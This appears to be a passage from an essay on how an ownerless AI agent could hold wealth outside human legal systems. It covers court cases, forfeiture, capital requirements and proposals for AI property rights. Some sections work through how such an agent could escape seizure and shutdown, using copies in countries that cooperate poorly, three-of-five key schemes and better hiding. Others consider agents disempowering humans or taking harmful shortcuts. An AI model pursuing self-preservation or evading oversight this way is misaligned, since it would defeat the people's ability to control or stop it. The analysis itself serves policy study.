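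A separate case showed that the token holders might have to pay as well. A hacker had stolen about $55 million through the same software, and some of the victims sued. In March 2023 another federal court in California let the case go ahead on the theory that the token holders were partners in a business. Partners can be personally liable for all of a business's debts, whereas shareholders in a company normally lose only what they invested. The token holders had given up this protection, the main one a company offers, by avoiding an ordinary company.

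The lesson for a fund run by software is that courts will look for people who share control and hold them responsible. Courts would treat the savers in the machine-run fund imagined in *Ascended Economy?* this way if those savers could vote. This approach would not work for an ownerless AI agent, because it has no voters.

The agent might get better treatment under *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Tornado Cash is a set of programs that mixes cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't tell who withdrew what. In August 2022 the Treasury banned Americans from dealing with it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. Six users sued. The law behind the ban lets the government block "property" in which foreigners have an interest, so the case depended on whether the programs were property.

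In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the core programs under sanctions law because they were not property. The court reasoned that nobody could own the programs, since their developers had permanently given up the power to change them in 2020 and nobody could stop anyone else from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. But in August 2025 a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on two other charges.

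The ruling gives an AI agent very little legal protection. It interpreted one sanctions law, which Congress could rewrite. It applied to programs that nobody could alter, and such programs are poorly suited to managing a fortune because an investor has to change its holdings and update its methods. The ruling also covered the programs and not the coins deposited in them, which still belonged to the people who had deposited them.

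If nobody owned the coins, taking them might be even easier. American prosecutors can bring a forfeiture case against property itself. In October 2025 they brought one against about 127,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $15 billion, which they linked to a fraud network in Cambodia. Anyone contesting such a case has to show a legal interest in the property. An AI agent that is not a legal person couldn't do so, and if no one else came forward, the government would win by default.

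### Where the computers are

Officials with a court order still have to get hold of the money. Whoever has the private key to a cryptocurrency account, a long secret number, can move its coins. An AI agent has to keep its keys on a computer, which sits in some country and belongs to somebody. Police can seize the computer or have its power cut.

Copies in other countries make the agent itself much harder to eliminate. When Swedish police seized the servers of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay in 2006, people had the site back online within about three days, though its founders later went to prison. An AI agent would have to restore itself. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models' success rate on its tests of the component skills of self-replication had risen from about 5% to about 60% in two years, but cautioned that models were unlikely to replicate themselves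 under real-world conditions.

However, copying the agent's keys along with its weights creates a new risk. Suppose an agent keeps one copy in each of five countries, and officials in each country have a 10% chance of seizing the local copy in a given year. If the seizures are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 1 in 100,000. But if every copy holds the full key, officials need to seize just one to get the agent's money, and the chance of that is 41% a year.

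The agent could reduce this risk by requiring signatures from any three of five separate keys. Officials would then have to seize at least three copies:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The yearly risk falls from 41% to a little under 1%, which still adds up to about a 58% chance of losing everything over a century. If the five governments worked together, the risk could be far higher. The agent would probably choose countries that cooperate badly, so its safety depends on their cooperation staying poor.

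The agent also has to pay for its computers. If it needed eight chips at $2 an hour each, running them all year would cost about $140,000. It would need $2.8 million invested at a 5% return to pay that bill. An agent that only held an index fund could run for an hour a month and pay under $200 a year, so the cost of computing is a serious obstacle only for an agent that has to work continuously.

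An agent may find it harder to get someone to take its money. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers agents whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a responsible person or company. One way to control them would be to require suppliers of computing power to refuse any agent that cannot show a registered identity. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, whom Pearson cites, compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality, which the authorities may presume to be acting unlawfully. Such a requirement would not stop an agent that ran a publicly available model on hardware it already controlled, or one that found a supplier who broke the rules.

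Pearson argues more convincingly that wealth held outside the legal system is hard to use within it. Agents could trade in their own currency, but to buy chips or electricity from people they would have to exchange it for one that people accept. They could not enforce a contract, and they could not safely buy land or leave money with a broker. An agent that can't own shares in its own name also can't hold an index fund, which looked like its easiest way to keep up with the economy.

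The agent could pay a person to hold the shares for it. But that person would be the legal owner and might decide to keep them. Beneficiaries can sue an ordinary trustee who steals, but the agent could respond only in ways that don't require a court, such as stopping the payments. This would bring back the agency costs that AI managers were supposed to remove, in a worse form.

Repeated attempts to shut agents down could also make the remaining ones harder to catch. Pearson compares this to antibiotics, which leave behind the bacteria that best resist them. If some agents are slightly better at hiding and can copy themselves, their copies will make up more of the population after each round of seizures. The same kind of selection could favour agents that save, but in this case officials cause it.

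### Should AI agents have property rights?

Some scholars would rather bring AI agents inside the law. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should have basic private-law rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. In Pearson's summary of the argument, an agent without such rights has no lawful way to pursue its goals, and people who discover those goals have a reason to shut it down. The agent's best strategy may then be to disempower people first.

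Suppose humans and an AI agent play a game in which each side gets 3 points if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose property and contract rights let them trade, which raises the value of peace to 5 for each side. If each side expects the other to stay peaceful, neither gains by attacking. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, so the rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it.

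The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the argument is weakest when AI agents gain little from trading with people. If agents eventually learned to do nearly everything they now pay people for, trade might add only 0.5 instead of 2. Peace would then be worth 3.5, less than the 4 from attacking. Property rights could speed this up by letting agents buy the factories and robots that make people less useful to them. Salib and Goldstein's case is therefore strongest while AI agents still need people, which is also when people have the most power to refuse them rights.

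The other worry is that the rights would let agents accumulate wealth and political power without limit. Alexander and Caviola accept that an AI system could use the right to own property or control companies to do this at everyone else's expense, although they add that a powerful enough system might do so without legal status. They suggest that a narrow ban, for example on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, would address this better than a general ban on personhood. Such a ban would block passive investment, the safest way for an undying agent to grow rich, but it would also leave the agent with less to lose from breaking the law.

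Pearson explores the opposite policy, requiring untethered agents to hold assets, as a thought experiment and not a recommendation. The idea comes from rules that make banks keep their own capital at risk. It depends on an old problem in the economics of law, that the threat of damages deters people only up to the value of what a court can take from them.

Suppose an agent can gain $50,000 by a shortcut that does $1 million of damage, with a 20% chance that a court makes it pay for the damage. If the agent already owns $10,000, the most it can lose is that plus the gain, or $60,000, so its expected loss is $12,000 and the shortcut is worth taking. If it already owns $1 million, its expected loss is $200,000, which is more than the gain, so the shortcut is not worth taking.

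This works only if the penalty falls on the agent that did the damage, but an agent can change its weights, spawn copies or abandon an account. Pearson discusses a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib to make an "algorithmic corporation" responsible. The corporation would hold the AI's resources and sign its deals with a registered key, and the agents would protect it because they needed those resources. But the proposal assumes an identifiable human owner, and an agent might spread its activities over so many corporations that losing one would hardly matter.

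A capital requirement sets a minimum on what an agent owns but no maximum. Pearson worries most that the agents that care most about money, and perhaps pursue it most ruthlessly, would end up with the most. The requirement would slow them only slightly. If an agent earned 5% a year on its investments, kept the required fifth of its wealth in cash and spent nothing, its wealth would still grow by 4% a year, twice as fast as an economy growing at 2%.

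Lawmakers could grant AI agents property rights but limit them, as they once did for companies. A New York law of 1811 let manufacturers form corporations easily, but only for 20 years and with no more than $100,000 of capital. States later dropped such limits, partly to attract business from one another. A cap on each AI agent's wealth would face the same pressure and be easier to evade. An agent that reached a limit of $1 billion could copy itself and give the next billion to the copy, unless the law treated all copies with the same aims as a single owner.
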